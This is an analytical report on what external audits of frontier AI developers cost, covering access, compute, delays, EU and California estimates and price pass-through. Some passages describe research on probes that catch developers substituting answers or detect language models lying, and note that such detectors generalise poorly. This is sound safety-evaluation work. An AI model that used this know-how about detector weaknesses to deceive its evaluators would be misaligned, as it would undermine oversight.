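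Developers and auditors spend longer deciding what to publish when the evidence is more sensitive. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. Apollo has agreed not to publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Somebody at OpenAI has to check each statement before the company attests to it. A person who knew about earlier dealings with the labs told Reuters that arguments arise because the information the labs most want to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

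A developer can limit the expense in several ways. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that the developer can't share directly. A developer can reuse accounts, rooms and standard contracts, so much of the set-up cost falls in the first year, though supervision and redaction recur with each audit. Some of the procedures exist already, because companies routinely give financial auditors access to their financial records and security testers access to their networks. But those auditors and testers seldom need to see unreleased models or training data, so the developer may have to design new controls for that material.

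### Computing power

The investigators at OpenAI used so much computing because many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the team relied on AI agents to read them. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators then had to check as best they could. Developers that run more AI agents internally will produce more records of this kind, so the computing bill for an audit could grow even if the number of auditors stays the same.

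OpenAI probably spent less than $400,000 to supply the credits, because that figure is their value at API prices, which normally include a margin over the cost of running the model. But if its computers were already running at capacity, it lost the whole $400,000 in sales to paying customers.

A compliance audit that relies on documents and interviews needs hardly any computing. Repeating a sample of the developer's safety tests needs some, and testing for a new danger needs more. The auditor has to run these tests again for each model. Developers would run many of them anyway, and Gomez and colleagues point out that many frontier developers have already built outside evaluations into their release process. An auditor who can use the same equipment adds less to the developer's costs than one who has to set up their own.

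### Whether computing can replace access

A developer that worries about its secrets might prefer to give an auditor more computing power, or more queries to the model, instead of more access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when that exchange works by simulating three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor of another model. They varied together how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries or responses it had to work with, and how large it was, which stood for the auditor's computing power. With the least access, the probe saw only the model's answer. With more, it also saw the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between input and output.

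One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's predictions, so anyone who collects enough of them can estimate it. For this kind of question, the developer can keep its model closed, pay for queries, and avoid most of the cost of secure access.

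In the second task, catching a developer that cheats, more computing and queries could not make up for missing access. The probe was given a query and a response and had to detect whether the developer had substituted the model's answer to a different query. The researchers measured its reliability by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Extra queries helped only up to about 100 per model. If a law requires an auditor to rule out this kind of deception, the developer will have to bear the cost of giving the auditor more access.

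The last task used four real language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored by a probe with 100 transcripts and access to one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and the one layer, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer might therefore satisfy an auditor by exporting one layer's calculations, which is less risky than opening the whole model. For Mistral's model, however, deeper layers continued to improve the score and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers, so a rule that suits one developer's model may require too much or too little from another's.

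These results show the direction of the trade-offs in a real audit's budget, but not the prices. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny, and "computing power" means the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop could train. The finding that more computing rarely helps therefore does not apply to the $400,000 of computing at OpenAI, which paid for a large model to read records. The researchers also had over a thousand training models for which they already knew the right answer, whereas a real auditor has a handful of models and no known answers. The charts of the trade-offs use the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well a typical probe does, although a cleverer method might do better still. The experiments leave out documents, logs and interviews, which are the main materials of a compliance audit.

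Goyal and colleagues also found that lie-detection probes scoring 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data averaged 0.67 on other types. Adding more transcripts of the original type usually made the scores on other types slightly worse. An auditor may have to pay for new examples of each kind of deception that matters instead of buying a standard lie detector, and a developer can't assume that last year's test will work on this year's model.

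EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding. A developer that saves money on secure access in this way can end up with an audit that takes six people four months and doesn't settle the question.

### Fixing what the auditor finds

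The cost of repairs is the hardest to predict because it depends on what is wrong. If nobody recorded who approved a launch, the developer may only need to add a form and remind staff to use it. If a safety filter fails, engineers may need weeks to rebuild it, and a fault that arose in training could require retraining part of the model. The first audit will probably find the most problems, since it covers years of practices that no outsider has checked. After that, repairs will come mostly from new models and procedures.

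Most of this spending should not be counted as a cost of the audit, because a developer that has promised a safeguard in its framework already has a legal duty to provide it. The audit only reveals that the safeguard is missing. Developers also pay for repairs when no law requires them to hire an auditor. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its findings and help improve its technology and procedures, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An audit may even save money if it finds a weakness before it leads to an incident.

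Some repairs are a true cost of auditing. A developer may add sign-offs and paperwork that satisfy the auditor without making anything safer, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into such box-ticking. Publication adds further expense because a developer that fears bad headlines may fix a minor fault faster, and at greater expense, than necessary. Homewood and colleagues list reputational damage among the drawbacks of compliance reviews.

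### Delay to a release

All of these costs are small beside the cost of holding back a successful model. Here is an illustrative calculation for a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter:

1. A quarter has about 92 days, so revenue is about $185 million a day, or $1.29 billion a week.
2. Suppose that a new model would add gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) equal to 5 per cent of revenue.
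3. A week's delay then costs 5 per cent of $1.29 billion, or about $65 million.

At that rate the developer loses about $385,000 an hour, so a 90-minute delay would cost about as much as a basic audit at the top of the guessed range, $600,000.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the estimated cost is proportional to it. A week's delay costs $13 million at 1 per cent and $129 million at 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the new model earns its full extra profit from the first day and that the developer never recovers the lost week. Customers take time to switch, and some who would have bought this week will buy next week, so the cost could be well below $65 million. It could be higher if a rival launches during the delay and customers choose its model instead.

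An outside evaluation delays a release only if it finishes last. If a developer's own safety tests take four weeks and an outside evaluator needs three weeks alongside them, the evaluator causes no delay. If the evaluator can't start until the developer has finished, the launch slips by three weeks, which costs about $195 million in the example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. An overrun costs the most at that point. Apollo wants evaluators to work throughout development for safety reasons, since some dangers arise long before a model goes on sale. Starting earlier would also leave less to do in the last week before release. The developer would pay for many more hours of evaluators' time but might still save money overall.

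Under the EU's code of practice, a slow outside evaluation can delay each new model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days. If each waited a week, the developer in the example would lose about $215 million a year. But only the days beyond the developer's own testing count as a cost of the outside evaluation. Nor does the delay count if the evaluator finds that a model breaches the developer's own safety limits, because the developer had already promised to hold such a model back.

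Developers don't have to delay a launch for the Illinois audit or the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, but either audit can slow a launch by taking engineers and managers away for interviews. A developer can schedule a short audit between releases, but with a major model released about every 110 days, a four-month audit would overlap with at least one launch.

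## How audit costs compare with the cost of building a model

Frontier models now cost so much to build that even an expensive audit adds only a small fraction to the cost. The size of that fraction depends on which audit and development costs are counted, and the published estimates, all of which are forecasts or guesses, differ widely in what they include.

### A 2023 estimate for the European Union

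The most detailed estimate dates from December 2023, when the EU was still negotiating how the AI Act should treat general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft. The nonprofit chose that article because it was the strictest version under discussion and would give an upper bound on the cost. Article 28b would have required developers to test their models with the help of independent experts, document them and run a quality management system. The Act that passed doesn't require the independent experts.

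External evaluation is the part of the estimate closest to a third-party audit. The calculation goes as follows:

1. An outside expert charges $3,000 a day and works ten days in each month of the evaluation, which comes to about €27,600 a month.
2. The developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help, at San Francisco salaries. They cost about €34,400 a month.
3. The evaluator charges another €30,000 for support and paperwork. The Future Society based this on fees for certifying other products, which ran from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products.
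4. A one-month evaluation therefore costs about €92,000. One in ten models trained with 10^24 operations fails and needs a second evaluation, which raises the average to about €101,000.
5. A model trained with 10^26 operations needs three months, at about €216,000, and nine in ten need a second evaluation. The average is about €410,000.

Nearly half the cost of the three-month evaluation is for the developer's own staff time. The remaining compliance costs are five extra employees to run internal evaluations and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The €360,000 figure comes mainly from a 2021 European Commission study.

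| | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million | 33-fold |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 | 1.8-fold |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 | 4.1-fold |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | None |
| All compliance costs | €823,662 | €1,414,243 | 1.7-fold |
| Compliance as a share of investment, as published | 1.34% | 0.07% | |

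The share falls so steeply because of the growth rates that The Future Society assumed. Training with 10^26 operations takes a hundred times as much computing as training with 10^24. The Future Society increased spending on chips, other hardware and electricity in proportion, but kept the staff bill at €41 million. It assumed that internal evaluation takes only a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing, and that the cost of documents doesn't change. Nobody had measured these rates. If compliance costs had grown in step with computing, the share would have risen.

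### What has changed since 2023

No private company had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations when The Future Society made its estimate. The Illinois Act now applies from that threshold, and outsiders do more work at such companies than was assumed in 2023.

The longest evaluation in the estimate takes 30 expert-days, or 57 with the expected repeats. Apollo's planned visit to OpenAI, with six people for four months, would take about 500 working days. At $3,000 a day, studying that one subject would cost $1.5 million. The estimate also leaves out computing power. METR used about $400,000 worth in six days at OpenAI, nearly as much as the whole €410,000 for an external evaluation.

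The Future Society expected outside evaluation to become routine, like a product or quality audit. The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are more demanding.

Building a model has also become more expensive. The Future Society's 2023 estimate put staff costs at half of what OpenAI spent on all its employees in 2022. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. At that rate, it spends €2 billion, the total investment in the 2023 estimate, about every six weeks. Even if an external evaluation now cost ten times the 2023 figure, or €4.1 million, it would be 0.2 per cent of that €2 billion.

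A more serious problem is that the estimate counts the full price of the chips as investment in a single model. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, The Future Society multiplied 25,000 chips by $12,500 each to get $312.5 million. It reasoned that a developer has to raise the whole sum before it can start, and that cloud companies often couldn't rent out enough chips at once. But the developer still owns the chips when training ends and can use them for the next model or to serve customers.

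The cost of building a model is much smaller if only the training run is counted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing AI, uses an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, from the research group Epoch AI. The Future Society puts the total investment in GPT-4 at €457 million and the compliance costs at about €1.03 million, which is 0.22 per cent of the investment but about 2.7 per cent of the cost of the training run. The investment figure is better for judging whether a company that can build such a model could afford the compliance work. The percentage based on the training run is closer to what compliance adds to the cost of one more model, although it leaves out failed experiments and most salaries.

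The same paper quotes a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a frontier model would soon cost about $1 billion to train and the next generation about $10 billion. A $600,000 audit would be 0.06 per cent of a $1 billion training cost.

Newer estimates of audit costs are scarce. Brundage and colleagues' rough guess, from $300,000 for a basic audit to several million dollars a year for the most thorough, is still the most relevant to frontier developers. Other writers repeat older figures for the AI Act as a whole. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the Act's duties, cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. If both figures described the same project, its development would cost about €2.4 million. That is the budget of a modest commercial product, so the 17 per cent can't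 be used to estimate the burden on a company spending billions.

### An amount or a proportion

American companies and advocates have disagreed about audit costs for a similar reason. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, summarised their comments in a 2024 report on holding AI developers to account. According to a footnote in the report's chapter *Required Evaluations*, the Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group considered the costs modest compared with the overall cost of development and small compared with the technology's impact.

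The Chamber gave an amount and the working group a proportion, and neither was writing only about frontier developers, so both could be right. A $300,000 audit is 15 per cent of the cost of a $2 million project and 0.03 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion one. The proportion matters more for frontier developers, but the amount could decide whether a small firm that wants to sell one AI product goes ahead.

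Protofect, a company that responded to NTIA, said costs vary with the size of the business, the complexity of its data and how much its product depends on AI. Hugging Face, another commenter, listed five things that drive costs: technical expertise, legal and standards expertise, knowledge of the setting in which people use the system, data creation and labelling, and computing power. The Future Society's estimate has no separate line for data or computing, so it probably understates the cost of testing a model for new dangers.

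NTIA concluded that governments and industry could limit the costs of mandatory audits, but it did not estimate the savings. With a shared standards board, each auditor would not have to write its own tests. Auditors could run specific queries on a company's data without receiving all of it, which should make protecting secrets less expensive. Commenters also proposed building on companies' internal checks and having trade associations or the government help with compliance. For a compliance audit like the Illinois one, using the developer's internal records would probably save the most.

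### How California forecast its audit costs

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) planned to require many businesses that handle personal data to have yearly cybersecurity audits, and it commissioned economists to estimate the cost. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) set out every step of their calculation in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. They sorted 25,167 businesses by revenue, then multiplied the hours an audit would take by an hourly rate.

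| Yearly revenue | Businesses | Hours per audit | Hourly rate | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 18,409 | 750 | $75 | $56,250 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 6,195 | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |
| Over $1 billion | 563 | 1,250 | $290 | $362,500 |

The rates rise with revenue because the economists expected small firms to use their own staff, medium-sized firms to hire a boutique auditor and the largest to hire the most established auditors. They cut the estimated costs by 30 per cent for firms that already assessed themselves using a recognised security framework. They estimated that 10 per cent of small firms, 20 per cent of medium-sized firms and 50 per cent of the largest did so. The first-year total was $2.05 billion. They expected costs in later years to be 15 to 30 per cent of that amount, because companies would already have set up their systems for the audit.

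Behnke and colleagues took the hours, rates and shares from conversations with people in the industry, so each input is a judgement. They tested the 30 per cent discount by changing it to 10 and then 50 per cent. The total barely moved, because most of the spending came from firms that didn't qualify for the discount. They did not run the same test on the hours, although any change in the hours changes the total by the same percentage.

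The $2 billion total is large mainly because so many businesses would need an audit, and about half of it comes from businesses with revenue under $100 million. An AI law like the one in Illinois covers a handful of developers. If ten of them spent $5 million each, the total would be $50 million, even though each developer would spend about 14 times what California expected its largest companies to pay.

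The agency cut its forecast sharply in 2025, before any business had bought an audit. It dropped several requirements, including a duty to explain why a security measure did not apply to the business, and estimated that an audit would take 25 per cent fewer hours. It also applied the 30 per cent discount to every business, reasoning that existing law already required reasonable security. For a company in the largest group without a security framework, these changes reduce the estimate from $362,500 to about $190,000. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* puts the ten-year cost of the full package of privacy rules at $4.8 billion, down from $9.7 billion, with audits making up 71 per cent of the new total.

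Officials forecasting the cost of an audit in Illinois would face the same choice about existing law. They could leave out most of the cost of keeping records, reasoning that careful developers already keep them for California and New York. The audit would then look cheaper, though developers would spend the same amount overall.

Researchers can't yet compare California's forecast with actual costs. The requirement is being phased in, and the smallest businesses have until 1 April 2030, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

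### Whether official forecasts run low

Business groups argued that the original California forecast was too low. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a review for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) pointed out that the forecast's wage figures excluded pensions, health insurance and payroll taxes, which together with overtime add 30 per cent or more. They also thought $150 an hour was low for an outside auditor. By their calculation, a 30 per cent rise in pay would add more than $1 billion to the first-year cost of the whole package, which the economists had put at $3.5 billion. They also objected that the forecast left out many continuing costs, as well as companies outside California that sell there.

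Genest and Williams were writing for a client that stood to benefit from a high estimate, but their point about pay is sound. Accounting for it would raise the audit cost for the largest companies from $362,500 to about $471,000. Counting companies from other states would increase the total but not the price of each audit. Most of the continuing costs they list, such as handling customers' opt-out requests, come from the rules on automated decisions and have little to do with auditing.

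Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument about pay in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). It examines the risk assessments that the same California rules require. Officials assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity contractors, the same work would cost $17,760.

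He also discusses a federal proposal much closer to AI audits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted developers of advanced models to report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. At California's top rate of $290 an hour, that would cost each company about $97,000 a year. Three industry groups called the estimate far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which is six to eight times as much, but she was probably not describing her own company's costs.

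The evidence that such forecasts are unreliable is stronger than the evidence that they are always too low. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork. It found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement and had few ways to check the results.

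Rinehart then asked three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours each rule would take. For California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year, well above the official estimate of 120, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. For the federal reporting rule, ChatGPT gave 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, compared with an official estimate of 333. He concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden.

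These answers are weak evidence. A chatbot told to act as a compliance officer at a fictional company has no timesheets to work from. Its answer depends on the wording of the question and on what people have written about similar rules, including industry complaints and the official forecasts. The three models were trained on much of the same public text, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation, and on the federal rule their estimates differed by a factor of four. Rinehart also couldn't check the answers, because companies had not yet done the work. A more capable model would have the same difficulty unless someone gave it real records.

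Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They gave the models long interviews with each person and compared the simulated answers with the person's own. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers were not based on interviews, and there were no real officers whose answers he could compare with theirs. He describes all the estimates as "heroic" and treats the chatbots' answers as a gut check.

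### A $5 million audit programme

Because the forecasts are so uncertain, this comparison assumes a high audit cost of $5 million a year for a developer. That includes the auditor's fee, the developer's staff time, computing and secure access, but not repairs or delayed releases. At California's top rate of $290 an hour, $5 million would buy about 17,000 hours, or eight to nine people working for a year. That is probably more than an Illinois audit needs and closer to the guess for the highest assurance level.

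Recent accounts let us compare this sum with the finances of the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), or about $67 billion a year at that pace. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the figures from press reports of an audited statement.

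Anthropic's spending on computing varies greatly with the period chosen. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

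| Yearly amount | What it represents | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | | |
| $16.7 million | FRONTIER Act's lower revenue line, spread over three years | 30% |
| $50 million | A small developer | 10% |
| $500 million | Illinois revenue line | 1% |
| $1.67 billion | FRONTIER Act's upper revenue line, spread over three years | 0.3% |
| $5 billion | A large developer | 0.1% |
| $13.07 billion | OpenAI in 2025 | 0.04% |
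| $67 billion | Anthropic at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.007% |
| **Spending** | | |
| $333 million | FRONTIER Act's lower spending line, spread over three years | 1.5% |
| $3.33 billion | FRONTIER Act's upper spending line, spread over three years | 0.15% |
| $17.9 billion | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure at its pace in the first half of 2026 | 0.03% |
| $34 billion | OpenAI's total costs in 2025 | 0.015% |
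| About $40 billion | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.01% |

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds cover 36 months, so a company that just meets the $50 million revenue threshold takes in less than $17 million a year. A $5 million annual programme would consume 30 per cent of its revenue, not 10 per cent. But the bill would require that company to have an annual audit only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the same period, or about $333 million a year. At that level, the programme would add 1.5 per cent to its spending. Investors would be paying for nearly all the company's work, so the share of spending is a better measure of what it can afford than the share of revenue.

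Research and development spending is a closer measure of the cost of building models than the computing figures, which include the cost of answering customers' requests. Anthropic's research and development spending of $9.74 billion over six months equals about $19.5 billion a year, and $5 million in audit costs is 0.026 per cent of that. Even if only a tenth of the spending went into the audited models, the share would be about 0.26 per cent.

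Owners care about profit, and an audit's cost is also a larger share of profit than of revenue. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for Anthropic's third quarter. At that margin, a developer with $500 million in revenue would make $55 million in adjusted operating profit, and the audit programme would cost about 9 per cent of that. Anthropic would make about $7.4 billion in a year, and the programme would cost less than 0.1 per cent of it.

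The table uses the same $5 million audit cost for every developer, though a smaller company with fewer models and staff would probably need a smaller audit. California's economists expected the cost to fall more slowly than revenue. They estimated $362,500 for a company with more than $1 billion in revenue and $56,250 for one with less than $100 million, so a company with a tenth of the revenue or less could still pay about a sixth as much. If AI audits follow that pattern, the shares for developers with the least revenue would be lower than the table shows but still well above the shares for those with the most.

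Errors in the forecasts therefore matter most for developers near the legal thresholds. If the audit programme cost $10 million instead of $5 million, a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on auditing. If Anthropic kept earning revenue at its third-quarter rate, auditing would have to cost about $670 million a year to take 1 per cent of its revenue.

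## Whether audit costs raise the price of model access

A yearly audit fee is the same whatever a developer charges, so it shouldn't change which price is most profitable. Suppose a developer can sell 100 units of model access at $10 or 80 units at $11, and each unit costs $4 to serve. The lower price leaves $600 after serving costs and the higher one $560, so the developer charges $10. An audit fee of $50 reduces those figures to $550 and $510, so $10 is still the better price. If there were no audit fee but each unit cost $7 to serve, the figures would be $300 and $320, and the developer would charge $11.

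An audit fee affects the price of model access mainly when it is large enough to make a developer leave the market. Unlike a cost that rises with each unit sold, the fee stays the same when a developer sells slightly less, so it gives the developer little reason to change its price or how much it sells.

### A worked example with equal firms

Economists often analyse markets with few sellers using a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. In a simple version, demand is P = a − bQ, where P is the price and Q is the total sold. There are n identical firms, each with marginal cost c and fixed cost F.

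1. A firm that sells q units makes a profit of (P − c)q − F. One more sale brings in P − c but lowers the price of all q units by b. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, so P − c = bq.
2. The firms are identical, so Q = nq and demand becomes P = a − nbq. Replacing bq with P − c gives P = a − n(P − c).
3. Solving for the price gives P = (a + nc)/(n + 1).

The fixed cost F does not appear in the result, so it can change the price only by changing n, the number of firms. Before fixed costs, each firm earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²), and it stays in the market only if that covers F. If the marginal cost rises by t, however, the price rises by nt/(n + 1), so a single seller passes on half of the increase, four firms pass on 80 per cent and nine firms pass on 90 per cent.

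Let a = 100, b = 1 and c = 20. Four firms would then earn 256 each before fixed costs, and five would earn about 178 each. If each firm has a fixed cost of 240, the market can support four firms but not five.

| Case | Firms | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| Audit costs each firm 10 | 4 | 36 | 6 |
| Audit costs each firm 20, before anyone leaves | 4 | 36 | −4 |
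| Audit costs each firm 20, after one firm leaves | 3 | 40 | 140 |
| No audit, but each unit costs 2 more to serve | 4 | 37.6 | 3.4 |

The price rises only if the audit fee drives a firm out of the market. Each firm can absorb a fee of up to 16, so a fee of 15 leaves the price at 36, while a fee of 17 eventually raises it to 40, or by 11 per cent. Once a firm has left, the extra amount customers pay is much more than the audits cost. At a fee of 20, the three remaining firms pay auditors 60 in total, while customers pay an extra 4 on each of 60 units, or 240.

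Customers would also pay more if the auditor charged by the unit. To collect 10 from each of the four firms, the auditor would have to charge about 0.63 a unit, which would raise the price by about 0.50. Each firm would keep a profit of 12, compared with 6 under the flat fee, because customers would bear part of the cost. The computing bill for continuous monitoring could act as a per-unit charge of this kind.

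Audit fees in the example are a far larger share of revenue than they would be for the biggest real developers. Each of the four firms has revenue of 576, so a fee of 10 is 1.7 per cent of revenue. A $5 million audit programme would be 0.007 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

### How the AI market differs from the example

When developers' marginal costs differ, the formula uses the sum of those costs in place of nc. If three firms have a marginal cost of 16 and the fourth has a marginal cost of 32, the price is still 36, but the fourth firm sells only 4 of the 64 units. If it leaves, the price rises to 37 instead of 40. An audit that drives out a small, inefficient developer therefore raises prices less than one that drives out a strong competitor.

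Audit laws also do not cover every seller. If only two of the four firms faced a new cost of t per unit, the price would rise by 2t/5, or 40 per cent of the cost, instead of the 80 per cent it would rise if all four faced it. The other two firms would hold the price down and take some of their rivals' customers.

In the example, a firm leaves the market if it loses 4. OpenAI stayed in the market in 2025 even though its costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion, because its investors expect profits later. Another $5 million a year in costs would hardly change their minds. But an audit bill could lead a small developer with little cash to raise its price sooner, if it has been charging less than its most profitable price to win customers.

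The products also differ, and developers choose prices more than quantities. A customer that depends on one model's skill at coding may not leave over a small price increase, which gives the developer power over price. But a developer that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to change it when it has to pay a fixed audit fee. A manager who instead sets prices by adding a margin to average cost would pass the fee on, although at Anthropic's size this would raise prices by well under 0.01%. A fee for each new model, as under the EU's code of practice, could stop a developer from launching a specialised model with few expected buyers.

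Studies of pass-through in other industries are of little direct help because they mostly concern fuel, ingredients, exchange rates and sales taxes, which add to the cost of each unit sold. The pass-through of a fixed compliance fee is harder to measure because the researcher has to know what the price would have been without the fee. An effect of a few thousandths of one per cent would be impossible to detect in a market where prices often change by a fifth or more.

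### From the API price to the deploying firm's price

If a developer raises its API price, the software company that makes the customer-service assistant has to decide how much of the increase to pass on to the shops. Suppose the company's costs are $1 million a year, of which 20 per cent is API fees. A 1 per cent rise in the API price then increases its API bill from $200,000 to $202,000, adding 0.2 per cent to its total costs. If it passes on the whole increase equally to 500 shops, each pays $4 more a year.

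API fees are a marginal cost for the software company because every conversation with a shopper uses the model. The company is therefore more likely to pass on an increase in those fees than the developer is to pass on an audit fee. Under the four-firm formula, the market price rises by 80 per cent of the increase if all four software companies use the same developer, but by only 20 per cent if just one uses that developer. That company would have to absorb most of the increase or change models.

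Prices would rise little even if every company in the supply chain passed on its audit costs in full. If a developer with $500 million in revenue recovered all of a $5 million audit programme from its customers, its prices would rise by about 1 per cent and the software company would pay the extra $2,000. If Anthropic recovered the same amount from its customers, the software company would pay about $15 more a year. The effect on costs would be four times as large for a firm that spends 80 per cent of its budget on API fees.

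### Bargaining and safety rules in the supply chain

Large deploying firms can negotiate their terms, and a negotiated price may reflect costs that a list price does not. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses a bargain between a developer and a specialist, a firm that adapts the developer's model to one field. The two first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of performance, and the specialist improves it further. Revenue equals the final performance, and each side knows the other's costs. In the main worked case, each side's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

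In this economic model, a developer that could dictate the terms would not always take all the revenue. If the specialist can improve the AI model at half the developer's cost, the developer would keep only two-thirds, because a larger share would leave the specialist too little reason to invest. Specialists respond to the terms by investing in the AI model, selling it as it is or declining the deal. A developer that passed too much of its audit costs on to specialists could lose both their effort and their business.

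Laufer and colleagues did not include a fixed fee, but one is easy to add. When the two sides have equal costs (both coefficients set to 1), revenue is 0.5, and splitting it evenly gives each a profit of 0.1875. If the developer also owes an audit fee of 0.05 and the two still want equal profits, the developer must take 60 per cent of the revenue. Each then makes 0.16, so the specialist's profit falls by slightly more than half of the fee. This assumes that the developer owes the fee only if the deal goes ahead, as might happen if the customer asked for a special audit of its own system. A developer owes the Illinois fee whether or not any one customer signs. Refusing a deal would not avoid the fee, so the fee gives the developer no extra bargaining power.

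Safety rules can shift costs between the developer and the specialist even if the price of access stays the same. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) added a regulator that sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product and both firms always obey the rule. The table applies the formulas to the paper's example, with equal costs and an even split of revenue.

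| Rule | Developer's contribution to safety | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the rule applies only to the specialist, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires in every version of the simple game in which the two firms share revenue. Rules for both firms can leave both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must invest too. Without the rules, the specialist has an incentive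 to cut back once the developer has paid for its share of the work.

The American audit requirements fall on developers, so they are not the kind of rule that backfires here. They don't match the third row either, because the Illinois audit checks whether a developer keeps its own promises and sets no minimum level of safety, while the model assumes compliance. The gains in the third row also depend on the generous assumption that customers pay twice as much for a product that is twice as safe.

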